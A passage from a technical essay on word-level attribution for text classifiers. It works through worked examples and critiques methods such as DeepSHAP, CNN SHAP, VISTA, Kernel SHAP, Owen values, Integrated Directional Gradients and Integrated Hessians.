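The shares are also exact in a narrower sense than one might expect, because a word's share doesn't equal the effect of deleting it. Deletion changes the divisor of the average too, so the raw output falls by $(w \cdot e_k - \bar{z})/(n-1)$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $w \cdot e_i$ over the document. Deleting "but" raises the output from 1.1 to 2.1, although its share is only −0.3. If a word's $w \cdot e_k$ is positive but below the average, its share is positive, yet deleting it raises the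 output. The shares do give the exact effect of replacing a word, because *n* stays the same. Replacing a word with a higher-scoring one always raises the document's score, as Dvořáčková and colleagues also prove. If the system adds up the embeddings instead of averaging them, each share also equals the effect of deletion.

In one experiment, Dvořáčková and colleagues ranked words across the whole collection, deleted the ten highest-ranked words one after another from the test abstracts, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The area under the curve was 0.50 for SMER, 0.48 for the better of two versions of LIME, 0.33 for SHAP and 0 for random words. The comparison probably overstates SMER's advantage over SHAP, because they ranked SHAP's words by average absolute score. A word that strongly lowers the prediction therefore also ranks high, and deleting it raises the probability.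 The proof is better evidence for the shares than this test.

It depends on both assumptions. Dvořáčková and colleagues note that with a nonlinear classifier, the document's output is no longer an average over its words. You can still run the classifier on single words, but the results need not combine to give the document's output. They also give no guarantee for embeddings that change with the surrounding text, unless you first average all of a word's embeddings into a single fixed one.

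### Splitting each dimension in proportion

A user who has the dimension scores and the word embeddings, but not the classifier's weights, could split each dimension's score among the words in proportion to their values in that dimension. Word *i* receives $s_j \cdot e_{ij} / \sum_k e_{kj}$ from dimension *j*. For the linear classifier, this gives the same scores as the table above. In dimension 2, the values are −1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 0.1. The dimension score of +0.2 is twice that sum, so each word gets twice its value, or −2.0, +0.4 and +1.8.

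The shares can be far larger than the score they divide. Suppose two words have values of 2 and −1.9 in some dimension, and the system adds them to get 0.1. Their proportions of that sum are 20 and −19, so a dimension score of 0.5 becomes word scores of 10 and −9.5. If the classifier is linear, these word scores are correct, because its weight on that dimension must be 5 and deleting the first word would lower the output by 10.

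With a nonlinear classifier, the proportional split can give absurdly large scores. Let the output be tanh(5.5*z*), an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, where *z* is the sum of the two words' values, 2 and −1.9. At *z* = 0.1 the output is about 0.5, as before. Deleting the first word lowers *z* to −1.9 and the output to almost −1, a fall of 1.5. Deleting the second raises *z* to 2 and the output to almost 1, a rise of 0.5. The proportional split still gives the words scores of 10 and −9.5, although no word can change this output by more than 2. Shapley values computed with the two words as the features would be 1.25 and −0.75.

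Errors in the dimension scores grow by the same factors. If a sampling method such as LIME misses the true dimension score by 0.05, the word scores are off by 1.0 and −0.95.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, provide a theory that covers this step, although they do not present it as a method for text. They consider models that feed into one another, such as a lender's model that takes another company's credit score as an input. Their method, DeepSHAP, starts at the last model and works backwards:

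1. It computes a score for each input of the last model, relative to a baseline.
2. It divides each score by the difference between that input's value and its baseline value.
3. It multiplies the result by the contribution of each earlier feature to that difference, and adds up the products for each earlier feature.

For a sum or average of embeddings with a zero baseline, this is the proportional split. The scores add up correctly at every stage, and each institution can pass scores back through its own model without revealing the model. An outside embedding service could in principle do the same for its customers, if both sides agreed on a baseline.

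Chen and colleagues derive their rules from a connection to the Shapley value, but passing Shapley values backwards does not in general produce the Shapley values of the words. In the tanh example, DeepSHAP also gives 10 and −9.5. Cancellation can also cause the opposite error, because Chen and colleagues set the quotient to zero when the difference in step 2 is zero. In a linear model, two words with values of 1 and −1 and a weight of 5 contribute 5 and −5, but the dimension score is 0, so both words would get 0, though the total is still correct. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on biological, health, image and financial data, where it was much faster than methods that treat the whole chain as a black box. Those results do not show how often such cancellations would distort explanations of text.

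### Continuing back through the pooling step

If the software can run the pooling step as part of the model, you don't have to divide the dimension scores among the tokens afterwards. Let *g* be the gradient of the output with respect to the document vector. When that vector is the average of *n* token embeddings $e_i$, the chain rule gives each embedding the gradient *g*/*n*. Multiplying this gradient element by element with each token's embedding produces a table with one row per token, and summing a row gives $g \cdot e_i / n$. These scores are computed at the token embeddings, so the arguments for summing apply here too.

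Gradient norms, which did well on BERT, are useless for this kind of classifier because every token has the same gradient, so every word in a document gets the same score. The scores differ between words only when the gradient is multiplied by each word's embedding.

Going back through the pooling step shows which word each score belongs to, but large opposite values remain a problem. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline shrinks all embeddings by the same fraction, so their sum shrinks by that fraction too. Each word's score is its value times the average slope along the path, and the dimension's score is the sum times the same slope. The dimension's score is therefore again split in proportion to the words' values, and the two words in the tanh example still get 10 and −9.5. The path covers only sums between 0 and 0.1, which excludes the flat parts of the curve, where the sum would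 be if a word were removed.

When a sentence encoder produces the vector, many layers lie between the words and the pooling step. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, computed integrated gradients from every element of the sentence vector back to every element of every input embedding. With 768 dimensions on both sides, each word gets 589,824 scores, which they reduced to one unsigned score with an L2 norm. They then checked whether informative words, meaning those that reveal more about the topic of a sentence, had higher scores. For one version of BERT, a measure of informativeness explained none of the variation in the scores before training on sentence similarity and 32% afterwards. For another version, which averages its output vectors, it explained 24% before and 23% afterwards.

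Such scores describe which words shape the vector. A classifier that uses the vector may ignore much of it, and the norm has removed the signs. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, describe a way to connect the two steps for image networks. They explain each embedding dimension as if it were an output of its own, and suggest that the explanation of a later task would act as a set of weights on these explanations. For text, let $a_{ik}$ be the integrated-gradients score of word *i* for element *k* of the document vector, summed over the word's own dimensions. If the classifier is linear with weights $w_k$, the score of the word for the prediction is

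$$\sum_k w_k\, a_{ik}.$$

This is exact, however complicated the encoder, because the integrated gradients of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the integrated gradients. It requires signed scores, so it has to come before any norm. With a nonlinear classifier, the attribution has to run through the encoder and the classifier together.

*MBExplainer* (2024) points out that, for networks that embed the nodes of a graph, explaining only the final model treats the embeddings as fixed and so ignores interactions among the parts of the graph that produced them. A text encoder can likewise combine "not" and "good" before the classifier receives the document vector. If an outside service runs the encoder and returns only vectors, the user has no gradients or known averaging rule, and has to alter the text and request new vectors to score the words.

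### CNN SHAP

Zhao and colleagues avoided the division by choosing a network in which each dimension of the document vector has one owner. Their convolutional network consists of filters, each of which responds to a short run of adjacent words called an n-gram. *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (2019) had already interpreted such networks through their n-grams. Zhao and colleagues added Shapley values and called the result CNN SHAP. It works as follows:

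1. A filter multiplies the embeddings of one, two or three adjacent words by its own weights, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero. It repeats this at every position in the text.
2. Max pooling keeps the filter's largest value and discards the rest. The program records which n-gram produced it. For "always do what you are afraid to do", their example has "are afraid" as the winner.
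3. The largest values of all filters form the document vector, and a final layer turns it into a prediction.
4. Kernel SHAP, a sampling method, estimates a Shapley value for each filter, and the winning n-gram receives it.
5. If several filters chose the same n-gram, the method adds up their scores. It then merges n-grams that overlap in the text and adds up those scores too.

They trained the network on 50,000 Amazon reviews of electronic products and set aside 25,000 for testing. It used fixed GloVe embeddings and had 50 filters for each length of n-gram, 150 in all. In a favourable review, the highest-scoring phrases were "no problems" (1.192) and "is the excellent" (0.834). In an unfavourable one, "be unusable" scored −0.517 and "horrible" −0.423. In a review that begins "i am extremely pleased with this tv", four filters selected "extremely pleased", and others selected "am extremely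 pleased" and "extremely pleased with". Merging these phrases produced "am extremely pleased with", which scored 3.749.

Keeping phrases whole distinguishes "no problems", which was among the ten most important n-grams for favourable reviews across the collection, from "the problem", which was among the ten for unfavourable ones. A score for "problems" alone would blur the two. However, the score of 3.749 does not show how much of the effect comes from "extremely" and how much from "pleased".

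That last step would be possible with this network. A filter's response is a weighted sum over the embeddings of its words, so one can split it exactly among them, as with the averaged embeddings. If the final layer is also linear, as it was here, the raw output is linear in the embeddings of the n-grams that give the highest filter responses, as long as those n-grams stay the same. Only the constants can't be assigned to any word.

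### What the filter scores measure

The largest scores must refer to the raw output, since no phrase can change a probability by 1.192. The raw output is a weighted sum of the 150 filter values. For a weighted sum, the Shapley value, which Zhao and colleagues estimate by sampling, is simply the filter's weight times the difference between its value in this review and its average value. A filter that responds less than usual therefore still gets a score, which goes to the n-gram that gave the filter its highest value.

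Filter 86, for example, selected "no problems" in one review, with a score of +1.192, and "never disconnect" in another, with a score of −0.206. Its weight is the same in both, so its value must have been above average in the first review and below average in the second. The filter probably responds to phrases like "no problems" and had only a weak match in the second review. "Never disconnect" therefore appears in the list of negative phrases, even though deleting it could only lower the filter's value and make the prediction less favourable.

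Max pooling also hides near ties. Suppose a filter has a weight of 2 and an average value of 0.30, and that "great unit" gives it 0.90 and "excellent service" 0.89. CNN SHAP assigns 1.20 to "great unit" and nothing to "excellent service". If the reviewer had left out "great unit", the output would have fallen by only 0.02, because "excellent service" would have taken its place. Shapley values with the two phrases as features would be 0.61 for "great unit" and 0.59 for "excellent service". Near ties like this are not rare, because reviews often praise a product twice.

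Merging can join words that do not belong together. One review contains the unpunctuated text "the speakers are not very good the picture ease of set up are fantastic". The merged list contains "good the picture ease of", with a score of +0.183. This phrase joins parts of two statements and drops the "not very" that made "good" a criticism. Longer chains also tend to collect the scores of more filters, which moves them up the ranking.

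Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with five reviews and a ranking over the collection. They report that summing duplicate scores worked better than taking the largest, but they give no figures. They also do not test whether deleting phrases changes the prediction. Most of the top phrases are plausible, but that is not evidence that the scores are faithful.

Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, dropped the sampling. They used the fact that a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, is linear within each of many regions of its input space. They trained on 20,000 Yelp reviews, again with 150 filters, and added a penalty that reduced the number of regions from 621 to 6 while accuracy stayed at about 91%. A network with a single linear layer after max pooling, the simple case in which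 the filter scores need no approximation, was equally accurate on this task.

Another weakness of their explanations is that they treat a filter's weight in the region as the importance of the n-gram it selects, although the weight does not depend on how strongly the filter responded. In the largest region of mostly favourable reviews, the filter with the highest weight selected "valley", "deer", "morning", "town" and "weekends" in the five top examples. Other filters selected n-grams that were partly padding, such as "good" followed by two padding tokens. One therefore needs to know how much a filter's maximum value changed the output, as well as which words produced it.

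### Removing tokens from a sum: VISTA

*VISTA*, which researchers at Infosys published in April 2026, sets out to show which words of a prompt matter to a large language model. It adds up the 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings of the prompt's tokens, subtracts one token at a time and compares the new sum with the old one. Each token gets three scores:

- **Angular deviation:** $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, where *θ* is the angle between the two sums.
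- **Magnitude deviation:** the change in the length of the sum, divided by the original length.
- **Dimensional importance:** a total over the 50 dimensions, which gives extra weight to dimensions in which the token's value has the opposite sign to the sum.

The importance of the token is the product of the three.

This procedure never runs the language model. Its scores depend only on the GloVe embeddings, so they would be the same for any two language models, including one with random weights. They are also the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", because a sum ignores word order. The paper calls the method model-agnostic, but that term usually describes methods like LIME, which can query any model, whereas VISTA queries none. Its scores can therefore match what a model relied on only by coincidence or because the model happens to treat words much as GloVe does. Good results on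 consistency or deletion tests would not show otherwise, since embedding length did well on both in Zaman and Belinkov's study without depending on the prediction.

The paper reports no evaluation, and its worked example is inconsistent with its formulas. The prompt "The AI system processes natural language effectively" has seven tokens. Subtracting each in turn leaves seven sums, which together equal six times the original sum. Multiplying each sum's relative length by its cosine with the original must therefore give seven products that add up to 6. The printed angular and magnitude scores allow a total of at most about 0.3. The paper also states that the magnitude score lies between 0 and 1, but subtracting "dull" from the sum for "dull but charming" gives 1.30, because "dull" no longer partly cancels the other embeddings. A further stage trains a statistical model to predict the ranks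 the formula produced, so it adds no information about the language model either.

These geometric scores would measure how much each word changes the sum, not how much it changes the prediction, even for a classifier that does take the sum of GloVe embeddings as its input. A word affects a linear classifier's output only through $w \cdot e_i$, so a word whose embedding is perpendicular to *w* can turn the sum and change its length considerably without changing the prediction. Running the classifier again on each reduced sum would measure the effect on the prediction, with one extra computation per word.

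## Scoring words as units instead of dimensions

Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value can avoid dimension scores by treating each word as one feature. They then remove whole words from the text and run the model on the rest.

### Removing whole words

Take the classifier that averages the embeddings of "dull but charming" and multiplies the average by fixed weights. If an empty text counts as 0, its raw outputs for all subsets of the three words are:

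| Words left in the review | Raw output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| dull | −7.5 |
| but | −0.9 |
| charming | 11.7 |
| dull but | −4.2 |
| dull charming | 2.1 |
| but charming | 5.4 |
| dull but charming | 1.1 |

Occlusion gives −4.3 for "dull", −1.0 for "but" and +5.3 for "charming". These scores add up to 0, although the output is 1.1.

The Shapley value uses the whole table. "Charming" raises the output by 11.7 if it is added first, by 9.6 after "dull", by 6.3 after "but" and by 5.3 after both. It is added first in two of the six possible orders, last in two, and between the other words in the remaining two, so its average contribution over the six orders is 8.3. The same calculation gives −6.1 for "dull" and −1.1 for "but", and the three scores add up to 1.1.

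Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for different subsets, as LIME does, but chooses the influence of each subset so that the fitted weights estimate Shapley values. In a text of *M* words, a subset of *s* words has the influence

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

In a 20-word review, this is 0.05 for a subset of one or 19 words, and about one millionth for a subset of ten. But there are 184,756 subsets of ten words and only 20 of one word.

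### What it means for a word to be absent

Deleting a word also changes the number by which this classifier divides the sum. If a zero vector replaces the word instead, the classifier still divides by three, and occlusion and the Shapley value both give −2.5, −0.3 and +3.9. For the same prediction, the Shapley value of "dull" is therefore −6.1 with deletion and −2.5 with the zero vector. Deletion compares the review with shorter reviews, while the zero vector compares it with reviews of the same length that have neutral gaps.

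Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define a word's absence: substitute a fixed replacement, average over replacements drawn from the data regardless of the remaining words, or average over replacements that tend to occur with the remaining words. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, and words are not.

Averaging over replacements that fit the remaining words keeps the text natural, but it can give a nonzero score to a word that the model ignores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "York" and 0 otherwise. "York" occurs in 10% of all texts and in half of those that contain "New". Knowing only that "New" is present raises the expected output from 0.1 to 0.5. In a text with both words, "New" therefore has a Shapley value of 0.2 and "York" has 0.7.

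Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared deleting words with replacing them with a mask placeholder. He studied language models adapted to return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in a single pass, without generating text. His most detailed faithfulness test used a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 100 texts from two tasks, inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and assessing the urgency of emergency cases from invented patient notes. The table gives comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted probability after removing between 1% and 50% of the words, for the inference task with three possible answers.

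| Ranking of the words | Deleting them | Inserting placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Kernel SHAP on probabilities | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Occlusion | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

The placeholder makes all four explanations look worse and the random ranking look better. Delaunay explains that these models never encountered such a placeholder in pretraining. The random ranking's improvement supports this, because a placeholder evidently disturbs the model even when it replaces an unimportant word. The random ranking also rose in the other three comparisons. BERT learned from texts with masked words, so its own mask token should disturb it less, but those texts did not have half their words masked.

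### The cost in model calls

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives formulas for how many times each method has to run a language model for *n* features. The table applies these formulas to words and adds Delaunay's limit of 512 subsets for Kernel SHAP.

| Method | Calls | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | *n* + 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Shapley values in a sliding window of 3 | up to 8(*n* − 2) | 64 | 144 |
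| Kernel SHAP, limited | up to 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Exact Shapley values, reusing outputs | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Exact Shapley values, no reuse | *n* · 2ⁿ | 10,240 | 20,971,520 |

How long this takes depends mostly on whether the model has to generate text. Delaunay reports 1.3 to 3.2 seconds for a 512-subset explanation on the faster single-pass models, with several requests running at once. An ordinary language model took about 15 seconds when he read the probabilities of its first output token, and 4 to 41 minutes when it had to write a structured answer or its reasoning. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models' predictions on financial text, also lists computation as a notable limitation.

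These methods can score generated text only after it is converted to a number. Naudot and colleagues compare the answer to each shortened prompt with the answer to the full prompt, using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. The resulting scores show which features keep the answer the same, but not which answer each feature supports.

Language models also usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Summing the Shapley scores adds and subtracts the value of each intermediate subset equally, so these terms should cancel. If the program reruns a subset each time and gets different answers, they don't cancel, and completeness fails. Storing one answer per subset restores completeness, but the explanation then depends on that sample and doesn't show how much the model's answers vary. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but doesn't guarantee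 the exact total.

The sliding window saves model calls by computing Shapley values among three neighbouring features while all others stay present. It moves along one feature at a time and averages the results. This works poorly when distant words can replace each other. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of ½, but a window that contains only one of them gives that word 0 because the other is always present.

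Naudot and colleagues also give an example with four features whose scores should add up to 2. They report a total of 1.25 with a window of two, but their algorithm, which keeps the features outside the window present, gives 3.25. The total still isn't 2, so their conclusion holds despite the arithmetic error. They also compared the methods using gpt-4.1-mini on prompts listing 4 to 10 symptoms. The window's agreement with exact Shapley values was more stable than occlusion's but less stable than the stored-answer version's. This comparison measures how well the shortcuts approximate Shapley values, not whether Shapley values are faithful.

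*TracLLM* (2025) reduces the number of model calls on long prompts by scoring groups of texts first, then examining the texts within the most promising groups. The paper proves that a group containing a relevant text has a Shapley value above zero in two simple cases: when any one relevant text is enough to produce the output, and when all of them are necessary. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar stored examples, and computing exact token scores for it. The scores are exact only for this substitute, so how faithful they are to the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

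### How faithful the word scores are

In Delaunay's deletion tests, LIME and both versions of Kernel SHAP had higher comprehensiveness than occlusion in all four combinations of task and question, but the differences among the three were mostly small. For urgency with three possible answers, for example, LIME scored 0.464, the two versions of Kernel SHAP scored 0.453 and 0.446, occlusion scored 0.433, and a random order scored 0.056.

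Occlusion did better on some other measures. On sufficiency, where lower is better, its log-odds score for the inference task was 0.277, against 0.289 for LIME and 0.287 for Kernel SHAP. This contradicts Delaunay's statement that the three subset methods consistently beat occlusion on sufficiency too. Occlusion was also best at finding the sentences that determined a patient's urgency. Between 55% and 56% of its top words came from these sentences, against 48% to 49% for Kernel SHAP and about 33% for a random ranking. Since occlusion needs only one call per word plus one for the full text, whether 512 calls are justified depends on what the scores are for.

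Kernel SHAP on log-odds is meant for very confident models. In such a model, removing one of two strong words may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Across four models, the log-odds version had significantly higher comprehensiveness when Delaunay measured the fall in log-odds, but not when he measured it in probability. The advantage is modest because the log-odds test uses the same scale as the explanation.

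### Why dimension scores do not add up to these word scores

One could also compute Shapley values for the embedding dimensions and add them up for each word, but this can give different scores from treating each word as a unit. For example, let the output be *a*·*b*·*c*, where *a* and *b* are dimensions of word 1 and *c* is a dimension of word 2. All three equal 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

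1. If the dimensions are the features, the output stays at 0 until all three have arrived, and the last one raises it to 1. Each dimension comes last in one third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding them up gives word 1 a score of 2/3 and word 2 a score of 1/3.
2. If the words are the features, the output stays at 0 until both words are present. Each word comes last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

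The scores add up to 1 in both calculations, so checking completeness does not reveal the difference. Word 1 gets a higher score in the first calculation because it has two dimensions that can arrive last. Adding unused dimensions to word 2 would not change this, so the problem remains even when all embeddings have the same length.

| Method | Dimension scores added up (word 1, word 2) | Words as features (word 1, word 2) |
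|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Occlusion | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The two gradient methods give a word the same score whether the features are words or dimensions, because the chain rule connects the word indicator to its dimensions. Occlusion and the Shapley value depend on which features one can remove separately, so the chain rule does not apply to them.

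Dimension-level Shapley values also depend on the choice of coordinates, even when summed into word scores. Rotating the dimensions of word 1 by 45 degrees gives new dimensions $p = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (b-a)/\sqrt{2}$, and the same output is now $(p^2 - q^2)\,c/2$. Since *q* is 0 at both the input and the baseline, it has no effect, and *p* and *c* each get a score of half the output. The score of word 1 changes from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model computes the same function. Treating words as the features gives word 1 a score of 1/2 in both coordinate systems.

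Many of the inputs that dimension-level methods require also don't match any word. The embedding of "charming" is (−0.4, 0.9, 0.6, −0.5). Keeping dimensions 1 and 3 and setting the others to zero gives (−0.4, 0, 0.6, 0), which is not in the embedding table. With four dimensions, 14 of the 16 possible subsets mix original values with zeros in this way, and with 768 dimensions, nearly all do. The model's output on such a mixture may not reflect how it treats any actual text. Deleting words can produce odd sentences, but every remaining position still contains the embedding of a real token. Integrated gradients also uses vectors that don't match any word, but Sequential Integrated Gradients limits this to one word at a time.

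### Owen's value for fixed groups

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players who belong to fixed groups, or unions. His value considers only the orders in which the members of each union arrive one directly after another. Suppose there are *m* unions, and player *i* belongs to union $B_k$, which has $b_k$ members. Owen's value for *i* is

$$\sum_{R}\sum_{T}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(b_k-|T|-1)!}{b_k!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\bigr].$$

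*R* runs over all sets of other unions, $Q_R$ contains all members of the unions in *R*, and *T* runs over all sets of other players in $B_k$.

In the *a*·*b*·*c* example, the allowed orders are *abc*, *bac*, *cab* and *cba*. Dimension *c* comes last in two of them, and *a* and *b* come last in one each, so *c* gets a value of 1/2 and *a* and *b* get 1/4 each. Adding the values of *a* and *b* gives word 1 a score of 1/2, which is its word-level Shapley value.

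In general, the contributions of all the members of $B_k$ add up to $v(Q_R \cup B_k) - v(Q_R)$, whatever order they arrive in. This sum is the contribution of the whole union, and its average over all orders of the unions is the union's own Shapley value.

Dimension scores can therefore be defined so that they add up to the word-level Shapley values. This does not justify adding up ordinary Shapley values for dimensions, because their orders mix dimensions from different words. It also saves no work if only word scores are needed, since those can be computed directly. Splitting a word's score among its dimensions requires additional model calls with partly replaced embeddings, and rotating the embedding space still changes the split.

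Owen's value is more useful when the members of a union mean something to the reader, such as the words in a phrase. Exact Shapley values for 20 words need 1,048,576 subsets of the text. If the words form five phrases of four words each, Owen's value needs only 1,152, because at most one phrase is incomplete at a time. However, someone has to choose the phrases first, and dividing the text differently can change the scores of single words.

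### Integrated Directional Gradients

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, set out to score phrases as well as words. Their group attribution problem is to assign an importance *v*(*S*) to every set of features *S*, given an input *x*, a baseline *b* and a family of meaningful groups of features. The features are embedding dimensions. Each dimension counts as a meaningful group, and so do the dimensions of each token, each word, each phrase and the whole text. The phrases come from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones.

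The method computes the scores in four steps:

1. For a group *S*, take the difference $x - b$ on the group's dimensions and 0 everywhere else. Dividing this vector by its length gives a direction $\hat z_S$.
2. Average the output's rate of change in that direction along the straight path from the baseline to the input: $\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(b + t(x-b)) \cdot \hat z_S \, dt$.
3. Take the absolute value and divide it by the total for all meaningful groups. The result is the group's "dividend", and all dividends add up to 1.
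4. Let *v*(*S*) be the sum of the dividends of all meaningful groups contained in *S*, including *S* itself.

In the toy review, suppose the baseline is zero, the gradients given earlier hold along the whole path, and "but charming" is a phrase. The absolute gradients for the four dimensions of "but" add up to 3.00, and the rate of change for "but" as a group is 0.80. Their sum is 3.80, and the total for all groups is 11.13, so "but" has a score of 3.80/11.13, or 0.34. "Dull" scores 0.31 and "charming" 0.27. The phrase "but charming" has a dividend of only 0.08, which is added to the scores of its two words to give the phrase a score of 0.69.

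Most of a token's score is therefore the L1 norm of its averaged gradient, divided by a number that is the same for every token. A group's rate of change is at most the sum of the absolute gradients of its dimensions, and with 768 dimensions it is usually far smaller. The method still reduces dimension scores to token scores, using a rule that depends on the choice of coordinates.

Sikdar and colleagues illustrate the method with "Frenetic but not really funny.", which the model XLNet correctly classifies as negative. The tokens "Fre", "net" and "ic" score 0.112, 0.080 and 0.076, and the word "Frenetic" scores 0.269. The word "but" scores 0.137, and "Frenetic but" scores 0.407. The word "not" scores 0.165, "really funny" scores 0.289, and "not really funny" scores 0.454. Apart from rounding, each larger unit scores at most about 0.001 more than the sum of its parts, so the groups' own dividends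 add almost nothing in this example, and the phrase scores are practically sums of token scores.

### What the eight axioms require

Four of the axioms come from cooperative game theory. No set may have a negative score, the empty set must score zero, adding features to a set must never lower its score, and the union of two disjoint sets must score at least the sum of their separate scores. The other four adapt conditions from integrated gradients. A feature that changes the output on its own must have a positive score, and a feature that never changes the output must add nothing. Features with the same role must count equally, and networks that compute the same function must get the same scores.

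Sikdar and colleagues defend the ban on negative scores by arguing that a rational player who could only do harm would do nothing. This argument does not apply to words, which cannot decide to do nothing. For example, the word "not" in "not funny" affects the output whether or not it supports the prediction. The method records the direction of each effect, but shows it only as a colour.

The method violates the axiom about features that never change the output, although the paper states that it satisfies all eight axioms. Let the output be $x_1$, let the model ignore $x_2$, and let both rise from 0 to 1. The meaningful groups are $x_1$, $x_2$ and the pair. Their rates of change are 1, 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so $x_1$ alone has a score of 1/1.71, or 0.59, while the pair has a score of 1. Adding the ignored feature therefore raises the score by 0.41. The paper's proof assumes that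 the rate of change is the same with and without the ignored feature, but including that feature changes the direction in which the rate is measured.

Sikdar and colleagues evaluated their method qualitatively, training three models on each of three collections of reviews and looking at how the scores treated negation. For each of two collections, they selected 100 examples by hand. They reject deletion tests because models were not trained on texts with missing words. They also list evaluation on natural inputs as an advantage of their method over five others, although its path from the baseline to the embeddings passes through points that correspond to no text.

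Since scores cannot be negative and every word adds to the total, longer phrases tend to score higher. In one of their examples, a model wrongly classified a review as favourable. The mildly positive opening, "Though Ganesh is successful in a midlevel sort of way", scored 0.176, while the longer, negative remainder scored 0.824.

### Interactions between pairs of words

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, score pairs of features with a method called Integrated Hessians. Integrated gradients gives feature *i* a score $\phi_i(x)$, which is itself a function of the input. Applying integrated gradients to that function shows how much feature *j* contributes to the score of feature *i*. For two different features, the result is

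$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+st(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt.$$

The pair scores in a feature's row, including its score with itself, add up to that feature's integrated-gradients score. All the pair scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

Janizek and colleagues score a pair of words by adding up the scores for every pair of embedding dimensions that takes one dimension from each word. The chain-rule argument for adding up integrated gradients also applies here, because this sum equals the result of applying word-level integrated gradients twice.

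In the *a*·*b*·*c* example, all nine scores are 1/9. The four scores within word 1 add up to 4/9, the four between the words also add up to 4/9, and word 2's score with itself is 1/9. If each word also gets half of the scores between them, the totals are the familiar 2/3 and 1/3. A word's score with itself is not the effect it would have alone, which would be zero here because neither word can change the output unless the other is present. For the same reason, one might expect the whole output to be an interaction.

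Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". The transformer DistilBERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its strongest interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". When the researchers added more negative adjectives to "a bad movie", the adjectives interacted positively with each other. DistilBERT's confidence was already 99.8% with one adjective, so each additional one reduced how much the others could contribute.

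The method needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network with ReLU activations, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores. On simulated data with five numerical features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the true interactions when the interactions were products. The correlation fell to 0.313 when they were minima and maxima, where a Shapley-based method reached 0.271. The evidence for text consists of examples.

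Delaunay tested interactions on text by instructing models to follow specific rules, such as rating a routine patient note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. Shapley interactions computed on log-odds recovered the relation between such interchangeable words in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 57% to 82% on probabilities. The test works only when the model follows the instruction, and the smallest model did so in 34% of cases.

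## Baselines and paths through points that are not words

Integrated gradients divides a change in the model's output among the words, but it runs the model on inputs that no text could produce. With a zero baseline, the halfway point for "charming", whose embedding is (−0.4, 0.9, 0.6, −0.5), is (−0.2, 0.45, 0.3, −0.25). The embedding table has no such row, and every other token in the review is also halfway between zero and its embedding. The token scores depend on the gradients at these points, whichever reduction produces them from the dimension scores.

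### Completeness does not fix the division

Let a path *γ* lead from the baseline to the text as *t* goes from 0 to 1, and let $\gamma_i(t)$ be the vector in position *i* along the way. Summed over its dimensions, token *i* gets the score

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \nabla_i f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma_i'(t)\,dt,$$

where $\nabla_i f$ is the gradient with respect to that token's embedding and $\gamma_i'$ is the speed and direction in which the embedding moves. Adding up all the token scores gives the total change in output along the path, $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, state this for every smooth path, and the straight line is only one of them.

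Suppose the output is *u*·*v*, where *u* and *v* are how far words 1 and 2 have moved from the baseline. Both go from 0 to 1.

| Path | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both words move together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Word 2 lags behind (*v* = *u*²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Word 1 moves first, then word 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Word 2 moves first, then word 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1 on all four paths, so all four pass a completeness check. The scores depend on the path here because the words interact. If the output were a sum of separate contributions, one per word, each word's score would be the change in its own contribution, whichever path was used. The Shapley value averages the scores over all paths that move one word after another, which in this example are the paths in the last two rows.

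### What the model does between words

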